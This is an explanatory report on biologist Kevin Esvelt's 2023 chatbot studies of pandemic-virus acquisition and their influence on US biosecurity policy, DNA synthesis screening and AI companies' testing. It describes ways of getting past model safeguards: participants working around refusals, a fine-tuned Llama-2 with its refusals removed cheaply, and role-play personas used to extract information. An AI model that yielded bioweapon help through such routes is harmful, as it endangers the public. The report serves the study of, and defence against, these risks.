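# Kevin Esvelt's influence on AI biosecurity policy and on AI companies' safety practice

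## Who is Kevin Esvelt, and what did his chatbot studies do?

Kevin Esvelt is a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on preventing biotechnology from causing a catastrophe. In 2023 he and his colleagues published two small studies of what happens when people ask chatbots how to obtain a pandemic virus. A chatbot is the usual form of a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. Governments, legislators, journalists and AI companies were then starting to ask whether such systems could help someone build a biological weapon, and Esvelt became one of the people they listened to. To judge how much he influenced their response, and whether his evidence justified it, we first need to know what the two studies measured.

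### From gene drives to pandemic viruses

Esvelt earned his doctorate in biochemistry at Harvard, where he invented a way to evolve useful molecules quickly in a culture of microbes. He then worked with the geneticist George Church on CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. According to his MIT Media Lab staff biography, *Kevin Esvelt*, he was the first to describe how CRISPR gene drives could alter wild populations. A gene drive is an engineered change that passes to far more of an organism's offspring than ordinary inheritance allows, so it can spread from a few laboratory animals through a whole species. Gene drives might help eradicate malaria, but a researcher working alone could, in principle, use one to change an ecosystem.

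By his own account, Esvelt had the gene drive idea in 2013 and told nobody until he was confident that defenders would have the advantage. A gene drive needs many generations to spread, sequencing reveals it, and a second drive can overwrite it. A fast-moving virus gives defenders none of these advantages. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Secure DNA* project page, gene drive happens to favour defence, but the next self-spreading technology may not.

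Esvelt (2022) set out this argument at length, before chatbots were part of it, in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The paper starts from the fact that skilled people can already build many viruses from a published genome sequence and made-to-order DNA. Esvelt estimated that about 30,000 people could do this. The United States had awarded about 2,500 virology doctorates in twenty years. He assumed that neighbouring fields had at least three times as many capable people, and that the American total was a third of the world's. He based the estimate on degrees awarded, and nobody had tested how many of those people could do the work.

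On this view, the 30,000 lacked knowledge of which virus to build. No publicly known virus that they could readily make seemed likely to start a new pandemic, because the obvious candidates spread poorly or most people have some immunity to them. Once a scientist credibly identified a likelier candidate and published its sequence, thousands of people could make it. In testimony to the US House of Representatives in December 2021, Esvelt (2021) had already estimated that no actors had access to such a weapon and that thousands soon would.

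This is why he objects to research programmes that look for dangerous animal viruses to prevent outbreaks. By the 2022 paper's estimate, there are more than a hundred pandemic-capable viruses in nature for every severe natural pandemic in a century, so any one that researchers identify would probably never have reached humans. If each identified virus also had a 1% chance per year of being deliberately released, identifying them would kill about a hundred people for every one it saved. That result depends on the 1% figure, which is Esvelt's judgement. He based it on a handful of historical mass murderers and called it conservative.

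The paper's remedies come under the three verbs of its title:

- Delay means keeping dangerous findings and dangerous DNA out of reach, through a treaty against experiments that identify pandemic viruses, legal liability for catastrophes, and checks on DNA orders.
- Detect means routine sequencing of wastewater at airports, to catch anything that is growing exponentially.
- Defend means protective equipment for essential workers and germicidal light in buildings.

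Medicine plays a minor part in this plan. Governments were aiming for a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new virus, but Esvelt pointed out that the omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus had infected about a quarter of Americans in that time. Esvelt (2026) went further in *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid*, an essay published in October, arguing that vaccines and drugs that work against naturally evolving pathogens will fail against a competent attacker who can study them and design a pathogen to evade them.

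Esvelt helped to found two organisations that act on parts of the programme. SecureDNA began in 2019 as a group of life scientists, cryptographers and policy analysts from several countries, and is now an independent Swiss foundation. It works on DNA synthesis screening, in which makers of custom DNA check what customers order and who they are, to catch dangerous sequences. Members of an industry consortium, which together cover an estimated 80% of the market, do this voluntarily. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024), which Esvelt co-authored, described a free alternative that any provider could run. The software scrambles both the order and the list of hazards before comparing them, so that the customer's trade secrets and the list itself stay private. In a trial on 67 million base pairs of real orders from the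 United States, Europe and China, over 99% of sequences passed, and the team found no random false alarms. The trial did not measure how many dangerous orders the system would miss.

SecureBio, the other organisation, is a non-profit that builds and runs tests of AI models' biological capabilities and has a project for detecting outbreaks early. The 2022 framework shapes its programme, and SecureBio still sorts its work into delaying, detecting and defending on its website, *Securing the future against catastrophic pandemics*. Others now run it from day to day. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) sign *SecureBio AI*, a review of the previous year's work, as executive director and director of AI.

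### The classroom exercise of June 2023

The 2022 paper was about people who already had laboratory training. If knowledge was the barrier for everyone else, an AI model that explains the scientific literature to anyone who asks might lower it. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as web search. To measure uplift, they need a control group that attempts the same task without the model.

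*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) had no such group. ("Dual-use" describes technology that can do both good and harm.) Esvelt was senior author of the study, which came out of an MIT course named Safeguarding the Future. Students without life-science training, together with some instructors, formed three groups of three or four. Anyone with graduate-level scientific training did not take part. Each group had one computer, on which it could ask up to 25 questions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and could also use GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source chatbots. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices. They had an hour to find out how a non-expert might try to cause a pandemic.

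At the end, each group reported what it had learned, and the paper is based on those reports. Together, the groups had obtained the names of four viruses, an outline of how laboratories produce viruses from synthetic DNA, references to published methods, and answers about obtaining materials. Two groups met occasional refusals and got past them, while the third met none. The chatbots made at least one serious omission, leaving out a requirement for making one of the four viruses. Nobody did any laboratory work or ordered anything.

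Soice and colleagues called the study a "qualitative classroom exercise" without repeated prompts or detailed records. They also noted that the students had earlier heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics, so the participants lacked technical training but had a better idea than most people of what to ask. Because they could search the web throughout, it is impossible to tell which findings came from the chatbots alone, or how much the same groups would have learned from an hour of ordinary searching.

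The paper acknowledges that chatbots could not yet take non-experts through the process of reliably causing a pandemic, "and certainly not in the course of an hour". Yet its abstract concludes that once someone credibly identifies a pandemic agent, LLMs will make it "widely accessible", including to people with little or no laboratory experience. Esvelt's older thesis connects the two claims. The authors judged all four viruses unlikely to cause a deliberate pandemic, and attributed the chatbots' failure mainly to the lack of public knowledge of a virus that could. They reasoned that the same kind of advice would become deadly if such a virus were identified.

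That reasoning holds only if someone with no training could have made the advice work. The authors, who know the field, judged that the chatbots had pointed to the methods and papers an expert would choose. Their judgment is evidence about the quality of the references, but an hour of conversation gives no evidence about whether a novice could follow them at the bench. The confident "will" in the abstract assumes both that the references were good and that a novice could follow them.

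Soice and colleagues ended with three recommendations. One was that outside specialists in catastrophic biological risk should test every new LLM larger than GPT-3 before its public release. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and was already much less capable than the models used in the classroom, so the rule would have covered practically every leading model that followed.

The paper also recommended that developers filter training data by removing hazardous publications, since a model cannot pass on or reason with information it never received. According to a preliminary assessment, removing less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, would eliminate nearly all of the risk but make models less useful in virology and a few neighbouring fields. The paper offered no experimental evidence for this. Two years later, in *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, slides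 for the California State Assembly, Esvelt (2025) described a finished list of such papers, compiled with the help of an expert survey, but said the method's efficacy was still untested.

The third recommendation was universal DNA synthesis screening, with proof that each provider checks orders against an up-to-date list. Someone who learned everything from a library would face the same barrier as someone who used AI. Organisations Esvelt co-founded have since begun to supply all three remedies. SecureDNA offers the screening, and Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio licenses evaluations to AI companies and provides lists of dangerous topics for filtering.

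### The hackathon of October 2023

Testing and filtering both assume that the developer keeps control of the model. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), again with Esvelt as senior author, examined models that the developer no longer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run or alter it. The largest such model at the time was Meta's Llama-2-70B. Meta had trained it to refuse harmful requests, but within days of its release outsiders had undone that training in smaller Llama-2 models.

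The study was a hackathon at MIT with 17 participants, a figure that Esvelt's 2025 slides round up to 20. They ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and none did research in virology. Over one to three hours, they tried to work out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, typing each question into two models side by side. "Base" was the standard Llama-2-70B. "Spicy" was a version that others had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a small set of examples, so that it would answer anything. Gopal and colleagues had also trained it a little on virology papers, which made no appreciable difference. Gopal and colleagues chose the 1918 virus because most people today have some immunity to its descendants, and they estimated a chance of about 95% that a release would fail to spread.

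The researchers told participants to announce their pretended malice in every prompt because they wanted to learn about future models with near-perfect safeguards, which did not yet exist. Llama-2's safeguards were imperfect, but they could detect a self-declared terrorist, so a run of openly malicious questions made Base behave roughly as a well-guarded future model would. Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instruction closely.

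Base almost always refused, Spicy nearly always tried to help, and all but one participant found Spicy much more useful. To judge participants' progress, the authors compared the chat logs with a checklist they had privately drawn up of the key information along each feasible path to the virus. Nobody obtained everything needed for any path, though one participant came very close. Invented references and other errors wasted a good deal of participants' time.

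The authors then asked Spicy the missing questions themselves and got an answer every time. They said the model could take a user along the easiest path in half an hour if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. But a person who can do that already has much of the expertise the model is supposed to supply. The 17 participants' results better show how much Spicy helped someone who did not already know the answers.

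Gopal and colleagues compared a guarded model, Base, with an unguarded one, Spicy, whereas Soice and colleagues made no comparison. The results show that removing the safeguards changed what users could get. Neither study compares AI with web search, so neither measures uplift. Esvelt's slides acknowledge this limitation of the hackathon with the note "No internet-only control; intended to assess uncensored models". The comparison between the two models is also unclear, because each participant used both at once and, according to the same slides, everyone based the next prompt on Spicy's answers. The logs therefore don't show how far anyone would have got with Base alone. Critics focused on the missing comparison with the internet, and the authors replied that they claimed only that LLMs make such information easier to use.

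The paper's firmest figures are that training Llama-2-70B cost Meta an estimated $5 million in computing and that removing its safeguards cost about $200. However much a developer spends on teaching an open-weight model to refuse, someone else can undo that training cheaply, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Esvelt and his coauthors concluded that releasing the weights of sufficiently capable models would spread the means of acquiring pandemic agents, however good the safeguards. They acknowledged that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached that level. They were confident that later models would, but they were extrapolating from the general pace of AI progress.

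Gopal and colleagues proposed liability as the remedy, an idea the 2022 paper had already applied to scientists who disclose pandemic agents. They expected the European Union's AI Act, then in draft, to place responsibility for a disaster on whoever had altered the model, quite possibly an anonymous person with no money. They preferred the approach used for nuclear power, where a plant's owner is liable for the damage it causes regardless of fault. A developer that released a model's weights, or failed to prevent their theft, would be liable for harm above a set threshold of deaths or economic loss, whoever caused it, and would have to carry insurance against it. Insurers would then want outside tests of what the model could do in biology. Premiums would rise with the danger, and a developer whose model offered no feasible path to catastrophe would pay nothing extra.

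## How did his work reach governments, Congress and the press?

The best-documented case of Esvelt's work reaching the US government is a demonstration at the White House in 2023. Congress and the press mostly knew his work through the classroom exercise, often without his name attached. DNA synthesis screening, the policy that has advanced furthest, had supporters long before he studied chatbots.

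### The White House demonstration

The New York Times reported in *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026) that Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. It gave him accurate instructions, including which materials to buy. He put the unassembled pieces into test tubes and packed them in a box. A colleague, whom the newspaper does not name, took the box to a White House meeting on biological risks.

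Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) opens with a similar scene. Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, enters the White House grounds with a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. It holds a dozen test tubes of ingredients for a possible pandemic agent, and a chatbot has supplied the recipe. Casagrande founded Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that tested chatbots for biological risks. Esvelt later used its results in his talks. Judging by how closely the descriptions match, Casagrande was probably the unnamed colleague, and the two boxes were probably the same one.

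By the Times' account, this was direct contact, although someone else presented the box. Esvelt is a genetic engineer who knew what to ask and could tell a good answer from a bad one, so the demonstration showed only that a chatbot could help an expert work out what to buy and that the expert could then buy it. It did not test whether a novice could have done the same, or whether Esvelt needed the chatbot.

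According to the Times, the demonstration took place nearly three years before its article, around the middle of 2023. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, that October. The officials who worked on the order may have known about the box, but this is a guess based on the dates.

### The Markey-Budd bills

On 18 July 2023, about a month after the classroom paper appeared, Senators Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced two bills on AI and public health. One would have directed a senior health official to assess whether advances in AI could create new biological or chemical threats, and to report to Congress. The other would have required the Secretary of Health and Human Services to write a strategy for responding to such threats.

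The Office of Senator Markey (2023) explained the bills by pointing to "increasing warnings" about AI and weapons, without naming a study. The "Background" section of the press release from Senator Budd's office, *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, described a paper on using AI to design toxic chemicals and a study "conducted by students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

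The release doesn't give the paper's title or authors, but the wording identifies it. Soice and colleagues warned in their preprint that AI "threatens to allow people without laboratory training" to obtain and release "viruses highlighted as pandemic threats", a passage the press quoted that September. Budd's staff wrote that chatbots can help "people without laboratory training to develop viruses highlighted as pandemic threats". They evidently worked from the preprint, so this is a documented citation.

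They also changed its meaning by turning a warning about what AI threatens to do into a finding about what it can do. The word "develop" suggests laboratory work that nobody did. They called it a study by students, which left out Esvelt, the senior author. A senator reading the note would not have learned that the evidence was an hour-long exercise with no control group.

The paper was only one influence on the bills. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had both worked on biological threats for years, endorsed the risk assessment bill, as did the Institute for Progress and the Federation of American Scientists. In June, Markey had also joined another senator in asking Congress's chief auditor to study the harms of generative AI in general.

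The strategy bill did not become law at the first attempt, and Markey and Budd later reintroduced it. Their new announcement, which NC Political News reproduced in *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats*, repeats the sentence about MIT word for word and adds a newspaper report about the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. It does not mention the studies with control groups that OpenAI and the research institute RAND had run by then, neither of which found a significant effect.

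### The Senate hearing of July 2023

A week after the bills first appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to a Senate subcommittee (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and that current AI tools could fill in some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all of them within two to three years.

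His evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had done with biosecurity experts, whom he did not name. He said that the company had briefed several US officials and that all of them found the results disquieting. No one mentioned Esvelt or the MIT exercise in the oral testimony.

Some of the witnesses' proposals resembled Esvelt's. Amodei wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by third parties, which is close to what Soice and colleagues had recommended the month before. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, urged the government to stop companies from openly releasing more large trained models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared such a release to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets and argued that the seller should bear some of the liability. Gopal and colleagues argued against releasing weights, and for liability rules like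 those for the nuclear industry, in October, after the senators had heard both ideas from Bengio and Russell.

### How the press described the evidence

Reuters covered the hearing in Bartz, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*. The article quoted Amodei's statement that AI tools "can fill in some of these steps" but left out his caveat that they do so incompletely and unreliably. It did report his view that AI could not yet help to build a biological weapon.

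In September 2023 Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, opened an article on AI legislation by saying that students in the classroom exercise, who were not scientists, had shown that they could "design a deadly new pandemic outbreak in an hour". The text is available from the Heinrich Böll Foundation under the title *Threats Like AI-Aided Bioweapons Confound Policymakers*.

The students had only collected information about known viruses and had not designed anything. Roll Call did not mention that the authors thought those viruses were unlikely to cause a deliberate pandemic, that the students had heard from experts beforehand and could use search engines throughout, or that there was no control group. It also said that the students wrote the paper.

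The preprint was also partly to blame, because the article quoted its statement that "Our results demonstrate that artificial intelligence can exacerbate catastrophic biological risks." That is a strong claim to base on a classroom exercise, and a journalist or Senate aide who read no further would have had little reason to doubt it. The example then influenced a debate about how to legislate. A congressional aide told Roll Call that the European Union's draft AI Act dealt with harms to individuals and neglected dangers to society, such as the design of biological weapons.

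By 2026 the coverage was more careful. The New York Times reported that Esvelt had continued to question leading chatbots, sometimes posing as a crime writer or an ethicist, and had shared some of the conversations. The reporters showed transcripts from him and other scientists to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. They also reported the companies' replies, the sceptics' argument that chatbots repeat what is already on the internet, and research in which AI gave novices little help with the full range of tasks needed to make a virus. However, Esvelt chose which conversations to share, so they show what a persistent expert can get out of a chatbot but not how often he failed.

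### DNA synthesis screening before and after the AI order

When Esvelt called for universal screening of DNA orders, the campaign for screening was already two decades old. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Private organisations were developing screening software by the middle of that decade. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* include recommendations from November 2022, seven months before the classroom exercise.

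AI policy gave the campaign for DNA screening a new route into government. Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the White House science office (OSTP) to act on screening. OSTP published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in 2024 and presented it as a way to manage the risks of AI. Under the framework, anyone with a federal grant for life-science research would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders. The executive order came four months after Soice and colleagues had asked for universal screening, but Johns Hopkins and others had been asking for years, so the match with Esvelt's advice doesn't show that he influenced the order.

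Esvelt did take part in carrying out the order. It gave tasks on AI safety to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, which asked the public for advice. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) replied on behalf of SecureBio in February 2024, with recommendations that included:

- describing biological risks in NIST's guidance on managing AI;
- testing models with practical tasks as well as multiple-choice questions;
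- red-teaming, in which people try to draw harmful output from a model, with testers of widely varying skill;
- standards for testing models before release, and identity checks on users of the riskiest ones.

The hackathon directly shaped one of these proposals. Citing the hackathon paper, Esvelt and colleagues suggested that developers test each model twice, once with its safeguards and once without them. If only the version without safeguards crossed a danger threshold, standards might prevent the developer from releasing the weights.

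The same letter concedes, as the 2023 abstracts do not, that current models "do not seem to significantly increase biological risk". It cites the RAND and OpenAI studies for this, but warns that the models were advancing rapidly. The letter is direct contact with NIST, though through a channel open to anyone, and it shows what Esvelt asked for but not what NIST did.

### The test of 38 DNA providers

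Researchers working under Esvelt also tested DNA providers' screening. They posed as a customer with no legitimate need for 1918 influenza DNA and ordered fragments of it from 38 providers. Esvelt reported in his 2025 slides for the California Assembly that 36 shipped the fragments.

This study is stronger evidence for policy than either chatbot study because it measured what companies did with actual orders, and the result was nearly unanimous. However, it was not about AI, and it tested only one virus, so it does not show how the same companies would treat orders for other pathogens.

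### Revocation, delay and a new policy

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and in May he signed his own order on the safety of biological research. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that the new order required agencies to revise or replace the screening framework. The replacement was more than a year late. The New York Times reported that in the meantime several leading biosecurity experts left the executive branch and were not replaced, and that budget requests for biodefence fell by nearly half. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) published a letter asking the White House science office whether it was considering tighter rules and what new powers it would need from Congress.

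The new policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Recipients of federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that NIST has checked. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

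NIST will also test suppliers and their software, whereas the government previously relied on companies' own assurances. Esvelt's group ran this kind of test on the 38 providers, and Soice and colleagues had asked for proof that companies were screening properly. Here too, the evidence shows that the policy resembles their work, but not that their work influenced it.

Esvelt welcomed the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, quotes him as saying he is glad the government has made a start and confident that misuse of DNA will become harder. He pointed out that the rules cover only researchers with federal funding, and hoped they would lead companies to screen every customer. The policy leaves out private laboratories, companies and individuals, as NTI also stresses, and a future president could change it.

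### The push for a law

Only Congress can extend screening to everyone. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have proposed making it mandatory. NTI lists two pending bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. It wants their sponsors to merge them and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

Esvelt is cited in the campaign for screening legislation, but its supporters have many other sources to draw on. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a policy paper in favour of uniform screening standards, cites his testimony to the Senate's homeland security committee. A summary of a screening bill by the advocacy group ARI (2026) lists an earlier bill, a letter from five Republicans and five Democrats in Congress, and the orders of both presidents. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins,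 2026) attributes the momentum to shared national security concerns, industry support and biosecurity incidents.

AI companies publicly backed mandatory screening in June 2026. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) carries a call for it from scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The cause is convenient for AI companies because DNA suppliers bear most of the cost of screening. It also fits Esvelt's argument that a barrier at the point of purchase works however the buyer got the information.

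SecureBio's research may have reached the letter's supporters indirectly. Wormuth, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, wrote when explaining why she signed that AI now outperforms many PhD-level virologists on questions about technical laboratory skills. That matches the main result of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio's 2025 benchmark of practical virology troubleshooting.

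### California, Britain and Brussels

Esvelt made his broadest requests on 27 May 2025, when he presented slides on chatbots and biological misuse to a committee of the California State Assembly. He spoke for himself, not for MIT. He put forward three options for regulation: liability, protection for whistleblowers, and compulsory safety testing with public reports that omit dangerous details. He suggested that lawmakers could confine the rules to large companies and that developers could limit the safeguards to particular scientific fields.

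Esvelt described the evidence more cautiously than the 2023 abstracts had. According to the slides, current models could give most malicious users only limited help, and uplift had arguably been small in early 2024. He expected substantial uplift within one to three years if progress continued at the same rate. Amodei had given the Senate a similar forecast of two to three years in July 2023, so the predicted danger was still roughly as far off almost two years later. Esvelt attributed this to models still making too many errors and users not yet having learned how to get the relevant information out of them.

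The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, thanks eight outside experts for reviewing it, including Bengio but not Esvelt.

SecureBio also has contracts with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the European Union's AI Office, which give it more regular contact with government than a single briefing or public comment would. Esvelt co-founded SecureBio, but other people now run it, so the contracts connect him to government only indirectly.

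## How much of AI companies' work on biological misuse can be traced to him?

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models for biological misuse before Esvelt's classroom study came out in June 2023, and he is not among the experts they are known to have used for that testing. His influence is easier to find in later work: tests built by SecureBio, lists of hazardous research to keep out of training data, and some private consulting.

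### Company testing before June 2023

OpenAI started first. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023), it hired about 50 academics and other experts in 2022 to spend six months trying to draw harmful output from GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in March 2023, describes tests of whether GPT-4 could help people obtain nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. The testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate.

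OpenAI had tried comparing GPT-4 with web search, which the classroom exercise did not do, but it published no data. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*, reported that no one had rigorously compared speed. One tester, the security researcher Lauren Kahn, spent about ten hours with the model and "didn't think it was that scary". The system card's acknowledgments list the testers by name, and Esvelt is not among them.

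Anthropic's work began around January 2023, six months before Amodei described it to a Senate Judiciary Committee panel. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published the day after the hearing, describes more than 150 hours of work. It reports that the model sometimes gave expert-level information, though not often in most areas, and that larger models did so more often. Anthropic had already responded by changing how it trained its models and adding filters to its public chatbot.

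The company did not name its experts, but Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, identified at least some of them. He wrote that his consultancy had worked with AI developers since February 2023 and that Anthropic had approached it first. His staff wrote several dozen questions covering the whole process of making and using a biological weapon, and asked each at least ten times because a chatbot's answers vary. The models made many mistakes but answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time. Older versions did significantly worse, so Casagrande expected the next generation to make fewer errors.

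This study was more systematic than the classroom exercise, and it began about four months before the paper appeared, so the paper cannot have prompted it. Esvelt might have advised Anthropic privately at that stage. The New York Times reports that he has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI, but not when or on what.

### The thresholds in safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy that ties stronger safeguards to stated levels of dangerous capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the first three, whose biological thresholds are similar:

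- Anthropic (2023) requires stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, once access to a model would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. A catastrophe here means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rates the risk as high if a model could enable someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a biological threat, or an expert to develop a new kind.
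- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) has one level for significantly helping a non-expert to develop a known biological threat and another for helping an expert to develop a new one.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, reported in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) that companies were converging on a threshold of "non-expert uplift". Soice and colleagues had also worried about non-experts. But OpenAI had already reported in March 2023 that GPT-4's information would be most useful to people without formal scientific training, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the companies took the idea from Esvelt.

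In its policy, Anthropic credits people other than Esvelt. It thanks ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR, for substantial advice, and says it will define the biological threats through workshops with "world-class biosecurity experts". Casagrande's firm held such workshops for Anthropic, with more than 20 specialists.

The policy also accounts for a weakness that Esvelt's hackathon demonstrated a month later: further training can remove a model's safeguards. A model counts as dangerous if someone could make it dangerous with further training that costs less than 1% of the original training, because Anthropic assumed that this would be enough to remove a model's refusals. By Gopal and colleagues' figures, removing the safeguards from Llama-2-70B cost about 0.004% of what Meta had spent on training it.

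The clearest documented link to Esvelt's studies is at OpenAI. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a controlled trial that OpenAI ran as part of its Preparedness Framework. It cites both of his 2023 papers, along with work by others, as evidence that people can get information about biological threats from chatbots, but notes that such findings don't show whether chatbots offer more than the internet does. The trial was designed to measure that difference. OpenAI therefore treated his studies as a reason to investigate, and got the test questions from Gryphon. Casagrande co-wrote the report.

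### Outside testing and the Virology Capabilities Test

Soice and colleagues wanted outside specialists to test every large new model before release. The leading companies now use outside tests of biological capability, many of which come from SecureBio. Mueller and Donoughe report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited SecureBio's tests in their safety documents.

The initiative for SecureBio's AI programme seems to have come largely from the companies. Mueller writes, in a note published with Donoughe's farewell essay *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, that the programme began "in response to demand from frontier AI firms". In it, he credits Donoughe with building the team and does not mention Esvelt. However, SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* lists both of Esvelt's 2023 studies among the organisation's publications, next to the tests that companies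 now use.

The best known of these is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues built with dozens of virologists with doctorates and published in 2025. Its 322 questions, many with images, are about diagnosing or fixing problems in laboratory procedures. They designed it to test the practical knowledge that scientists usually gain at the bench, because models were already doing very well on textbook-style quizzes. To get a question right, a person or model must select every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones.

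The virologists answered questions chosen to match their own specialities and could search the web. They averaged about 22%, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on the whole test. o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Götting told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the result initially shocked his team. The test measures the quality of advice, not whether someone could carry it out, and Mueller and Donoughe call the link between test scores and real-world risk an open question. AI companies helped pay for the VCT, a test of their own models, through the Frontier Model Forum.

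SecureBio has since built harder tests, including some in which the model has to carry out a task. In one set, ABC-Bench, AI agents attempt steps in assembling viral DNA. Biologists with doctorates averaged 24%, and leading models matched or beat them. Mueller writes that major developers use ABC-Bench before releasing new models.

Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, included a SecureBio test of whether a model can design DNA that both assembles correctly and escapes DNA synthesis screening. Every model tested managed one or the other, but none could reliably do both. The test was one piece of evidence among several, as Anthropic also had experts try to get the model to help with biological threats. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 safeguards and wrote that it was "not sure" how uplift on a test translates into the real world. OpenAI had been similarly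 cautious about GPT-5.2 in December 2025, describing it as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm.

This is still weaker than the rule Soice and colleagues proposed, because companies choose their own tests and decide what to do about the results. SecureBio runs some assessments itself and also licenses tests to developers, though it keeps at least one for independent use. An outside tester may also have little power. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told the New York Times that an AI company hired him to test a chatbot, which then described how to plan an attack. The company added some safeguards, but he considered them insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the company.

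### Removing hazardous knowledge

Esvelt has been more directly involved in efforts to limit what models know. He co-authored the WMDP benchmark (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, covering closely related material that is not dangerous to publish.

The WMDP paper used the benchmark to test "unlearning", which removes knowledge from a model after training. Researchers find the pattern of internal activity that represents a hazardous subject, then alter the model to disrupt it. In the paper's experiments, this cut scores on the biology questions to near the level of guessing and left most general abilities intact. Esvelt wrote in his 2025 slides that unlearning, if it works, would be fairly hard to bypass in a model that stays on the company's servers.

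Training-data filtering removes hazardous material before the model learns it. Esvelt and his colleagues compiled his list of hazardous papers by turning the topics from their expert survey into keyword searches on an academic search engine. In the slides, Esvelt says that many developers have the list, then asks whether they use it. He also warns that someone could give a model the papers that were filtered out.

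Mueller and Donoughe report that in 2025 SecureBio supplied lists of dangerous topics that "were directly fed into the design of several frontier models". They don't name the models or say whether the lists were based on Esvelt's.

Companies have disclosed a little about their own data filtering. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had removed hazardous biological knowledge from the training data of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, using filters it had first used for GPT-4o. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so OpenAI was filtering a year before Esvelt's slides, though well after his 2023 recommendation. Also in August 2025, Anthropic described an experiment in which filtering reduced a model's performance on questions about weapons while preserving its other abilities. This was some evidence for a method that Esvelt had called untested three months earlier.

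Some specialists would go further than Esvelt. David Manheim, who studies biological risks, told Transformer that developers should leave out the microbiology of infectious diseases altogether, though he accepts that this would make models less useful for some research.

### Open-weight models

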